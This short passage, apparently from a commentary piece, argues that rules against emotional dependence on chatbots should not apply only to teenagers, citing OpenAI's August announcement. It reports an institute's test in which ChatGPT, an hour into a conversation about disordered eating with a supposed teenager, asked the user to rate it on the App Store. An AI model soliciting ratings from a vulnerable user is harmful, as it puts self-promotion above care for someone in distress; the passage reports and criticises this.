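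Restrictions on minors make the most sense for things that are acceptable for adults but not for children, such as sexual role-play. There is much less reason to limit a rule against emotional dependence to teenagers, as OpenAI's August announcement did. During the institute's tests, an hour into a conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked the supposed teenager to rate it on the App Store, which would have been just as inappropriate with a 30-year-old.
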